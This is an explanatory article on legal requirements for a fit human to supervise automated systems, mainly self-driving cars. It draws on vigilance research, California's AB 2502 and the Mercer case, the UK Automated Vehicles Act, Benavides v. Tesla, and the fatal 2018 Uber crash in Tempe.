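# Legal requirements for a fit human to be present when AI operates

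## What the law asks of the human beside the machine

Many laws allow a machine to drive, fly, diagnose or take actions on a computer only if a suitable person supervises it or stands ready to step in. These rules are fit-human requirements. In California, for example, a drunk person may ride home in a driverless taxi but may not sit behind the wheel of a car that software is steering. Californian courts look for "volitional movement" of the vehicle, meaning that the accused deliberately made it move. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2502* (2026), an analysis of a bill on drunk driving, concludes that a person in the driver's seat who intentionally does something to move the car probably "drives" it, even with automated functions switched on. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone in the back of a fully autonomous car who never touches a control was driving at all.

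### Presence, fitness and authority

A legal requirement for a fit human can have three parts. Presence is where the person must be, whether at the controls, elsewhere on board, at a remote desk or in a chain of approval. Fitness covers the person's sobriety, wakefulness and health, as well as their licences and training. Authority is the person's real power to stop, change or refuse what the machine does.

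A rule can secure one part of effective human supervision and miss the others. If the law requires only that someone occupy the driver's seat, a driver who is asleep complies with it. A licence shows that its holder once passed a test, perhaps twenty years ago, but not that they are sober now. A remote supervisor with a stop button has the authority to intervene, but may not notice the need to if they are looking at another screen. A doctor may be sober, qualified and in the room but have no practical way to overrule the software before the next patient comes in.

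California defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle almost entirely by presence. According to the Senate committee, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. This is a workable way to decide who owes legal duties, but it leaves open whether that person could do anything useful in an emergency.

### What the rules are for

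The obvious purpose of requiring a human is to catch errors. For example, if the software misses a pedestrian, the person can see the pedestrian and brake. This works only if the person is present, fit and authorized to intervene, all at the same moment and without warning.

A second purpose is to have someone to hold responsible. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, supporting AB 2502, argued that "vehicle automation does not eliminate driver responsibility". For this purpose, it matters more that the person is identifiable than that they are capable. The danger is that someone who had no real chance of preventing a crash may be blamed for it, while the company that designed the system is not.

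Legislators may also want to slow deployment until regulators know more about how the machines perform. Paying a person to be in every vehicle keeps fleets small in the meantime, even if that person never intervenes. Such a requirement makes sense only if someone has decided what evidence would end it. A rule meant to protect jobs achieves its purpose by requiring companies to pay those wages, so it can succeed fully without preventing any accidents.

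Another purpose of having a human present is to reassure the public. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that people would remain in automated systems partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Passengers have good reason to be reassured by a pilot who can land the aircraft, but not by an attendant with no controls.

Most rules have several of these aims, so arguments about them can easily shift from one aim to another. If a rule is meant to protect drivers' jobs, evidence that drivers catch few errors does not refute it. But supporters who want to protect jobs cannot claim that the rule also improves safety without showing that the person in the seat makes a difference.

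### What the driving levels expect of a person

Lawmakers writing rules for cars can use the terms of an existing engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016. It grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and California's Vehicle Code refers to it by name. Three of the levels matter most for fit-human requirements because the person's role is quite different in each.

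At Level 2 the software controls steering and speed, but the person still has to watch the road, respond to whatever appears on it, and supervise the software throughout. According to SAE's public chart, reprinted in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the education campaign PAVE, you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

At Level 3 the automated system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The person may stop watching the road but must remain receptive to a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. SAE also expects the person to notice and respond to certain failures elsewhere in the vehicle. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarises this in *Levels of Automation* by saying that the driver "must be available to take over upon request". Someone reading a newspaper may be available in that sense, but someone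 who is drunk or asleep is not.

At Level 4 the system drives within set conditions and handles its own failures, and nobody is expected to intervene. NHTSA describes the person's part as "you ride". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that someone in a Level 4 car may still need to drive to reach the destination, for instance when the journey continues beyond the area where the system works. Nobody needs to drive to keep the car safe, so a drunk owner would come to no harm but might be unable to finish the journey.

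The levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, as the same guide points out, so a person's duties can change mid-trip when one feature hands over to another. The levels also don't settle what counts as driving in law. On SAE's chart, the user of a Level 3 system is not driving, but the version of AB 2502 that the Senate committee analysed in June 2026 would count the movement of a Level 3 car as driving for drunk-driving offences. That is sensible if the person may have to take the wheel shortly. A later wording, in CalMatters's record of the bill, refers instead to driver support features that need a person to supervise them, which in SAE's terms go no higher than Level 2.

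### Watching for something that rarely happens

Level 2 depends on a person's ability to keep watching while almost nothing goes wrong. Psychologists have studied this ability since the Second World War, when British aircrew used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and had strong reason to try hard, yet they missed more radar blips as a flight went on. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

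Mackworth built a simple imitation of the radar operator's job and published his results in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. It occasionally skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev puts the rate at twelve skips in twenty minutes, or about one step in a hundred. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

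Detection fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume on military crews. This decline in the detection of rare events as watching time grows is called the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found it in many other tasks, typically with at least half of the eventual loss in the first fifteen minutes.

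Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline in detection. A half-hour break restored performance fully. In another version, participants watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but when a message came after an hour urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. In a third version, he added a second display showing an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where he warned participants to expect more signals. The warning had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) interpret Mackworth's work as a whole as showing that breaks, interruptions and feedback on performance help, while simply urging people to be attentive does not. On that interpretation, the telephone call worked because it interrupted the task. A legal duty to "remain attentive" seems much like urging people to be attentive, so it may not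 help either.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Watchers may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from the background. They may also change their criterion, wanting stronger evidence before they report a signal because they have seen few and come to expect few. Klein and Feltmate give weight to a third possibility, that people on a long watch stop attending for stretches of time. The answer matters for enforcement because a camera that follows a driver's eyes can catch someone looking away, but not someone who looks at the road while thinking about something else.

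Mackworth's laboratory task may be easier than real supervision in one way and harder in another. His participants had a signal every couple of minutes, whereas a person supervising good software may wait weeks for a serious error, and the National Academies chapter reports that people detect signals less accurately when the signals come less often. But a road gives a driver more to look at than a blank dial. The same chapter describes experiments with complex displays of 6 to 36 signal sources in which the decline in detection was small or absent over several hours, although participants still missed a fair number of signals. Mackworth's results therefore shouldn't be used to estimate a failure rate for drivers. It is safer to infer that a person's attention at the start of a shift is a poor guide to their attention an hour later.

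Watching also takes effort. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a review by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, contradicts an older view that monitoring takes little effort.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Noticing a fault is difficult, and so is responding to it. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, argues that a designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, rather than tasks chosen because people do them well. Usually these are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

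Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice. Takeovers also tend to come when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation of operators would not have.

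Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. A person who must take over suddenly has very little information to act on. A driver answering a takeover request doesn't have that time to prepare either, but can see most of what matters by looking up, which the operator of a chemical process cannot do.

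A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person can, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". The person cannot follow the decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the decision in the first place, she asked, on what basis does the person reject the computer's answer? Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

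Bainbridge overstated one part of her case. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A loss of around 10 percent is much smaller than that claim implies. A tired watcher still catches many errors, and an imperfect check can be worth having. Her argument about fading skill does not depend on the half-hour limit, and it poses a problem for any law that treats a licence as proof of fitness, because supervisors get less practice as automation improves. She recommended regular spells of manual control, simulator training, and automatic systems that fail obviously. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

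Even fully awake supervisors can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experimenters have measured this bias particularly among doctors.

### Two senses of "legal fiction"

Critics sometimes call fit-human requirements legal fictions, but lawyers use the phrase more narrowly. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, quoted in *The Ethics of Legal Fictions* (Stern, 2017), defined a fiction as either "a statement propounded with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or "a false statement recognized as having utility". For example, English courts accepted the plea that Bordeaux is in London so that they could hear a dispute that the parties would otherwise have had to take to France. Everyone in court knew the plea was false. A fiction in Fuller's sense is therefore neither a lie nor a mistake. The encyclopedia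 entry *Constitutional Fictions* compares fictions, as Fuller saw them, to scaffolding that lawyers can remove once it has served its purpose.

In the looser sense, a legal fiction is a requirement that a person satisfies on paper without being able to do what the law supposes. Legislators and passengers may sincerely believe the false part, that a supervisor will notice the fault and react in time. This is closer to what Smith (2007) calls "new legal fictions", the false or untested factual premises on which judges base legal rules, sometimes to avoid admitting that they are making a choice of values. Smith argues that the benefits rarely justify the loss of candour. The same complaint applies to a statute justified on safety grounds when its real purpose is delay or employment, and scholars of human oversight have extended it to laws on automated decisions generally.

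A requirement is fictional in this looser sense when the ordinary conditions of the job, such as the time available, the length of the watch or the lack of a working control, prevent even someone who is trying from doing what is expected. Occasional failure does not make it fictional, since a sober, trained driver who misses one hazard in ten is still a real safeguard.

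## Drunk, sleeping and distracted drivers in cars that steer themselves

In California it is a crime to "drive a vehicle" under the influence of alcohol or drugs, or with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more. No statute defines "drive" for this purpose, so the definition comes from the courts. In the leading case, the arresting officer never saw the man's car move.

### What it means to "drive"

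A police officer found Barrie Mercer slumped over the steering wheel of a legally parked car with its engine running and its lights on. When the officer woke him, Mercer began pulling at the gear lever as if he were already driving. He smelled strongly of alcohol, but he refused a chemical test, saying "I wasn't driving". The Department of Motor Vehicles revoked his licence for three years because of the refusal.

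The state's Supreme Court sided with Mercer. In *Mercer v. Department of Motor Vehicles*, Chief Justice Lucas (1991) reasoned that in everyday speech driving a vehicle means making it move, and that courts should read criminal statutes strictly. The legislature had also defined a "driver" elsewhere as someone who "drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle", which suggests that driving and being in physical control are different. California's first drunk-driving law, passed in 1913, made it illegal to "operate or drive" while intoxicated, but legislators dropped "operate" in 1923. Lucas concluded that the offence requires volitional movement of the vehicle.

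The ruling was narrow. The officer had no warrant, so the arrest was lawful only if the offence took place in his presence, and he had not seen the car move. Prosecutors can still prove movement with circumstantial evidence. The Senate Committee on Public Safety cites a case in which a court found enough evidence of driving when a car was standing on a freeway, more than a mile from the on-ramp, with its engine running and its only occupant in the driver's seat.

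Most states have broader laws. In 1991, Lucas counted 43 whose laws covered "operating" a vehicle or being in "actual physical control" of it, and courts in most of them did not require movement. Many upheld findings against people asleep at the wheel of a stationary car with the engine running. Wisconsin's statute defined "drive" as exercising physical control over a vehicle's speed and direction while it was in motion, and "operate" as activating any control needed to put it in motion. Pressing a button to start an automated journey is clearly operating under these definitions, but it is driving only if choosing to let software steer is a way of controlling the steering.

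"Actual physical control" may reach further still. *My Car Is My Designated Driver* (Carson, 2021) examines Alabama's version, under which courts look at all the circumstances and ask whether a person had the power to determine the vehicle's movements. They have applied it to someone behind the wheel of a broken-down car under tow. Carson thinks the occupant of a fully autonomous car is probably not driving it but could still be in control of it, and so could be guilty. She calls that result irrational and proposes an exemption, since the occupant has no part in the driving.

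In California, by contrast, the drink-driving offence may not cover a drunk passenger who summons a driverless car from the back seat. The state's jury instructions describe driving as intentionally causing a vehicle to move "by exercising actual physical control over it". The passenger has caused the car to move, but without touching anything that steers, accelerates or brakes. Leaning forward and grabbing the wheel could count as driving, as a Californian court held in 2011 about a front-seat passenger in an ordinary car. A passenger who engages the technology from the back seat may count as the car's "operator", but the offence does not use the word "operate", and *Mercer* makes it hard for a court to treat that word as implied.

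This gap is probably good when the car needs no human help. Lucas saw a legitimate reason to keep the narrow rule, which was to encourage drunk drivers to pull over and park until they were sober. Letting them ride home in the back of a driverless car has much the same merit, but this reasoning doesn't extend to cars that still need a supervisor.

### Asleep on the Bay Bridge and in Vacaville

In 2018 the California Highway Patrol found a man passed out behind the wheel of a Tesla that had stopped on San Francisco's Bay Bridge. He told the officer who woke him that the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to CBS News' *Tesla Driver Found Asleep On Bay Bridge*, he tested at over twice the legal alcohol limit. His car was stationary, as Mercer's was, but its position in the middle of a bridge was evidence that he had driven it there. A court later convicted him.

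At about 11 a.m. on 25 March 2026, a member of the public called the police about an unconscious man in the driver's seat of a car travelling through busy streets in Vacaville, a city between San Francisco and Sacramento. The caller followed the car's progress and told officers where to find it. Price (2026), in *Driver passed out as self-driving car kept moving*, reports that officers arrested the man on suspicion of drunk driving. The police did not name the make, but KTVU's *Man passed out in Tesla driving through California city* identified it as a Tesla from its door handles and its ability to drive itself.

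An unconscious person cannot intend anything, so a prosecutor would have to rely on what the driver intended when he set off or switched the system on. That works well if he was already drunk, but less well if he set off sober and drank on the way, because his last deliberate act of driving then came before the alcohol took effect. The prosecutor could answer that the journey is one continuous act. The question hardly arises with an ordinary car, because a drunk driver has to keep steering.

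The Vacaville car also shows why sleeping at Level 2 is dangerous. A conventional car crashes or stops soon after its driver passes out, whereas this one kept driving through traffic. The automation may well have prevented an immediate crash, but the only person who could have corrected its next mistake was asleep.

Drivers elsewhere have made the same excuse as the man on the Bay Bridge. Arizona officials said in response to one of them that a driver must be "ready to intervene at any moment", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Tesla driver blames 'self-driving' tech for 80-mph work-zone DUI*. Level 2 automation does require this, and a person at twice the alcohol limit cannot do it.

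### The rise and veto of AB 2502

Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 2502 in February 2026, citing the Bay Bridge arrest and similar stories from around her district. She blamed misleading advertising for persuading people that they could drink if Autopilot was on. The first version of the bill defined "drive" to include the volitional movement of a vehicle with Level 0, 1, 2 or 3 automation. Motoring clubs, police associations and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the bill, nobody registered opposition, and the Assembly passed it 74–0 on 23 April.

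Staff of the Assembly's public safety committee doubted that the new definition would change much, because volitional movement was already the test for every vehicle, whatever its level of automation. They also saw a risk in listing only Levels 0 to 3. A drunk passenger in a Level 4 car might climb into the driver's seat and begin to steer. Existing law probably treats that as driving, but a defence lawyer could point out that the new definition stopped at Level 3.

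The Senate removed the SAE levels. The enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, instead covered vehicles with "driver support features" that require a person to supervise them. Read alone, the first sentence of the definition covered nothing above Level 2, but the second added features that require a person to take direct control when asked, so Level 3 was still covered in substance. The third sentence excluded features that need no supervision and will never ask anyone to take over, which describes Levels 4 and 5.

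The bill's wording was still awkward. It included Level 3 features among those that require supervision, although in SAE's terms a Level 3 driver does not have to supervise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 572*, an analysis of a bill on crash reporting, added to the confusion by using "driver support features" to describe Level 2 cars. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the Vehicle Code already had a defined term for Level 2, "advanced driver assistance system".

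The Senate passed the amended bill with no votes against, and the Assembly accepted the changes 79–0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2026. In his veto message, reproduced by CalMatters, he said he shared Pellerin's aim but objected that undefined terms such as "driver support features" could make it "more difficult to hold dangerous drivers accountable". He argued that officers, prosecutors and courts might have to settle complex questions about a car's software before deciding whether a drunk person was legally driving. He added that the Bay Bridge driver had been "arrested, prosecuted, and convicted of DUI" under existing law. He asked the legislature to return in 2027 with a framework covering responsibility across vehicle technologies and traffic offences.

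Newsom's point about software is strong, and better drafting would only partly solve the problem he raises. The original version had defined terms, but an officer at the roadside cannot see whether a car is at Level 2 or Level 4, and one model may offer features at several levels. Any law that exempts some automated cars lets the accused argue that theirs was exempt. Under *Mercer*, the prosecutor only has to show that the person deliberately made the car move.

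His point about the conviction is weaker, because one successful prosecution of a Level 2 driver in 2018 is little evidence of how a Level 3 case would go. At Level 3, the manufacturer tells drivers they can stop watching the road. The bill would have made clear to those drivers that drinking was still forbidden, but it would not have settled the case of someone who sets off sober and drinks on the way, because it kept the phrase "volitional movement".

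### How quickly a Level 3 driver can come back

A Level 3 driver may look away from the road, so safety depends on how quickly they can respond to a takeover request. The AAA motoring clubs, which supported AB 2502, told legislators that drivers must often respond "within seconds" and that an impaired driver cannot do so safely.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) timed how long 26 sober drivers took to resume control of a self-driving car travelling at 70 miles per hour on a simulated motorway. The car prompted them at intervals, when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds (roughly 140 metres of travel) when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds (190 metres) when they were reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds (about 800 metres).

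In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning before they reached an obstruction in their lane. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. A short takeover time can therefore mean that a driver took the wheel before understanding the situation on the road, which is the lack of preparation that worried Bainbridge in the control room.

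Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled average takeover times from 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers were slower when the situation was less urgent, when they were holding a device and when they were doing a visual task. They were quicker if they had already experienced a takeover in the study. This last result is a reason to expect drivers on the road to be slower than those in such studies, because an owner whose car has driven faultlessly for six months has had no recent practice and isn't expecting a test.

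Wiedemann and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested 36 drivers in a simulator after a placebo and at blood alcohol levels of 0.05 and 0.08 percent. At 0.08 percent, the Californian limit, drivers took longer to re-engage and controlled speed and steering less well. At 0.05 percent, the impairments were fewer and less clear. This supports applying the ordinary drink-driving limit at Level 3, even though drivers may lawfully do things there that would be reckless at Level 2.

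Car makers can reduce the danger by giving drivers more notice to take over and by designing the car to stop itself if they don't respond. UN Regulation No. 157, an international technical standard for Level 3 lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins such a stop. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but not for the slowest. It is unlikely to be enough for someone deeply asleep, even if they are sober. Stopping in a live traffic lane is much safer than not responding at all, but it is still dangerous.

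### Separating how the car drives from the state of the person

Some American states name someone or something other than the occupant as the operator. Florida once had a rule like California's, under which the person who engaged the technology was the operator. Since 2019, Florida's traffic chapter has treated the automated driving system itself as the operator while it is engaged, unless the context requires otherwise. In 2017, Texas legislators made the system's owner the operator for the purpose of judging compliance with traffic law. Alabama's law on automated commercial trucks makes a remote driver the operator. Carson points out that such a driver could face a drunk-driving charge in Alabama without being in the state.

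Rules that make the automated system the operator work well for speeding and red lights, where the fault lies in what the vehicle did. They fit drink-driving badly because software cannot be drunk. Florida's drink-driving offence also covers being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, so these rules may not protect a drunk person sitting within reach of working pedals. They also don't help anyone using Autopilot or a similar Level 2 feature, because they apply only to systems that can perform the whole driving task.

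Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for how a car drives from the duty to be fit to drive. It creates a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could control the vehicle while an authorised self-driving feature drives it. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator holds the company that obtained the authorisation responsible. But the person must still be qualified and fit to drive, so being drunk remains an offence. They also keep duties unrelated to steering, such as having insurance.

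When the car issues a transition demand, the Act's name for a takeover request, the user-in-charge has a set period to resume control. A user-in-charge who ignores the demand loses their immunity when that period ends. If a vehicle's authorisation requires no user-in-charge, everyone aboard is a passenger and a licensed company must oversee the journey. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

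This suits Level 3 better than either version of California's AB 2502. A person who lawfully looked away should not be held responsible for a swerve they had no chance to prevent, but they have no excuse for being unable to respond to a clear request. The scheme depends heavily on regulators authorising only cars that can cope when the person fails to respond. It also shifts the argument in court to new facts that only the vehicle's data can settle, such as whether the feature was engaged at the moment of the crash and whether the request came in time.

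### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide the blame for a crash, while a criminal court has to decide whether a person is guilty. In August 2025 a Miami jury divided the blame for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The driver, George McGee, was sober and awake, but he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while his Tesla Model S was on Autopilot. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

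Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding, was not looking at the road, and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had sold a defective system and encouraged drivers to trust it too much. The jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. McGee had settled separately, so only Tesla was on trial.

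The jury divided the money very differently from the fault. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it.

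Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several outside groups filed briefs on its side in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a business coalition led by the Chamber objects to a legal duty to fit features that are not industry standard. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share.

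The foundation's argument confuses who was mainly to blame for the crash with whether Tesla deserved punishment. Even if McGee was mainly to blame, Tesla could still deserve punishment if its own conduct was bad enough, which is a fair subject for appeal. The Chamber's objection matters more for fit-human requirements. A manufacturer that relies on drivers to supervise its software can foresee that some will reach for their phones, and the appeal may help decide how much it must do about that. If it only has to warn them, it can use Level 2's assumption of an attentive driver as a legal defence, whether or not drivers are likely to pay attention. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

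## Paid safety drivers: the Tempe crash and Tesla's robotaxi monitors

George McGee was a customer, so Tesla could only warn him and design the car with his likely lapses in mind. A company that tests automated cars has far more control over its safety drivers, whom it employs to intervene if the automation makes a mistake. It can select, train, film and dismiss them. The first automated test car to kill a pedestrian had a safety driver at the wheel, even though this control ought to make safety drivers the most dependable human supervisors on the road.

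### The last six seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the timeline from the car's data and cameras in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

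| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first assumed stationary, then assumed to be travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
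| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle directly in the car's path; a one-second pause begins | Looking down |
| 1 | Pause continues | Looks up at about this moment |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the driver steers | Turns the wheel |

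The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, which it discarded every time the object's classification changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

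Uber deliberately added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When avoiding a collision called for very hard braking, the software held off for a second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not warn the driver when the pause began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit when the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

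Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set this to switch off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard car and a dummy. That car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly before impact.

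Volvo's system was off and Uber's own braking was restricted, so Uber relied on the driver in the emergencies where she would have the least time to act.

### Would an attentive driver have avoided the crash?

Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car was coming out of a bend when the radar first detected her, so even a careful driver might not have seen her until 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who saw her then could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

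Two to four seconds is enough for someone who is already watching the road, but probably not for someone who has to return their attention to it. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator typically needed longer to take over, although they faced no emergency and so had less reason to hurry. Uber's procedures reflected this by requiring safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake.

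Vasquez was not doing this job. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

It is less certain what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's route and let her log events, but its data showed that she had not touched it. Her video-service account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a different, later explanation from her lawyers, who said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger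 seat while she looked at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee.

The streaming records show what was playing but not where she was looking, so they cannot settle this. If her lawyers were right, how Uber communicated with its drivers may have contributed to the distraction. On either account, she looked away from the road for long periods and clearly failed to do her job.

The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. That description is somewhat generous, because she had a phone out from the start of the trip, whereas Mackworth's participants missed signals even though they were trying to watch the clock. The crash is therefore weak evidence about whether a conscientious safety driver can stay alert, and much better evidence of what happens when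 an employer assumes that its drivers are conscientious and seldom checks.

### From two people to one

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It said a new tablet had made recording easier and that it could run more cars with one person in each.

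The second person had also been an informal check on the first, since few people would watch television at the wheel with a colleague beside them. Removing that person gave the remaining driver a reason to look away from the road, because she now had to use the tablet herself.

Cameras inside the cars could have replaced some of this supervision, but Uber's managers rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even with these occasional checks, they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers should have realized that the problem was common enough to look for systematically. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

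The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for three contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

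### A qualified driver in the right seat

Vasquez met almost every condition that a law might set for a safety driver. She was in the driver's seat and held a valid licence. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had since driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A police specialist in drug recognition examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test, although this is weaker evidence of sobriety than a blood sample. Investigators found no sign of fatigue. She could also have taken control immediately by touching the brake or turning the wheel.

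There was no reliable check that the safety driver was paying attention. There was also no backup if she was not, since Uber had removed the second person and disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

Arizona's rules did not fill this gap. The governor's executive order of 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement confirming, among other things, that a car could reach a safe state if its automation failed. Companies with a person in the car did not have to send one, so Uber never did. The state therefore asked for less evidence about a car with a person inside, even though the car depended on that person in an emergency.

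Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with a second person back in the car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a compulsory break after two, and drug-tested them regularly. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. Uber's own simulation indicated that its updated software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and prevented the crash without the driver's help.

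### Who answered for Herzberg's death

A year after the crash, Wamsley (2019) reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that an Arizona prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The prosecutor came from neighbouring Yavapai County because the local office had a potential conflict of interest. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the decision did not exonerate Uber and might be little guide to future cases. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

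Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that a crash became inevitable once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

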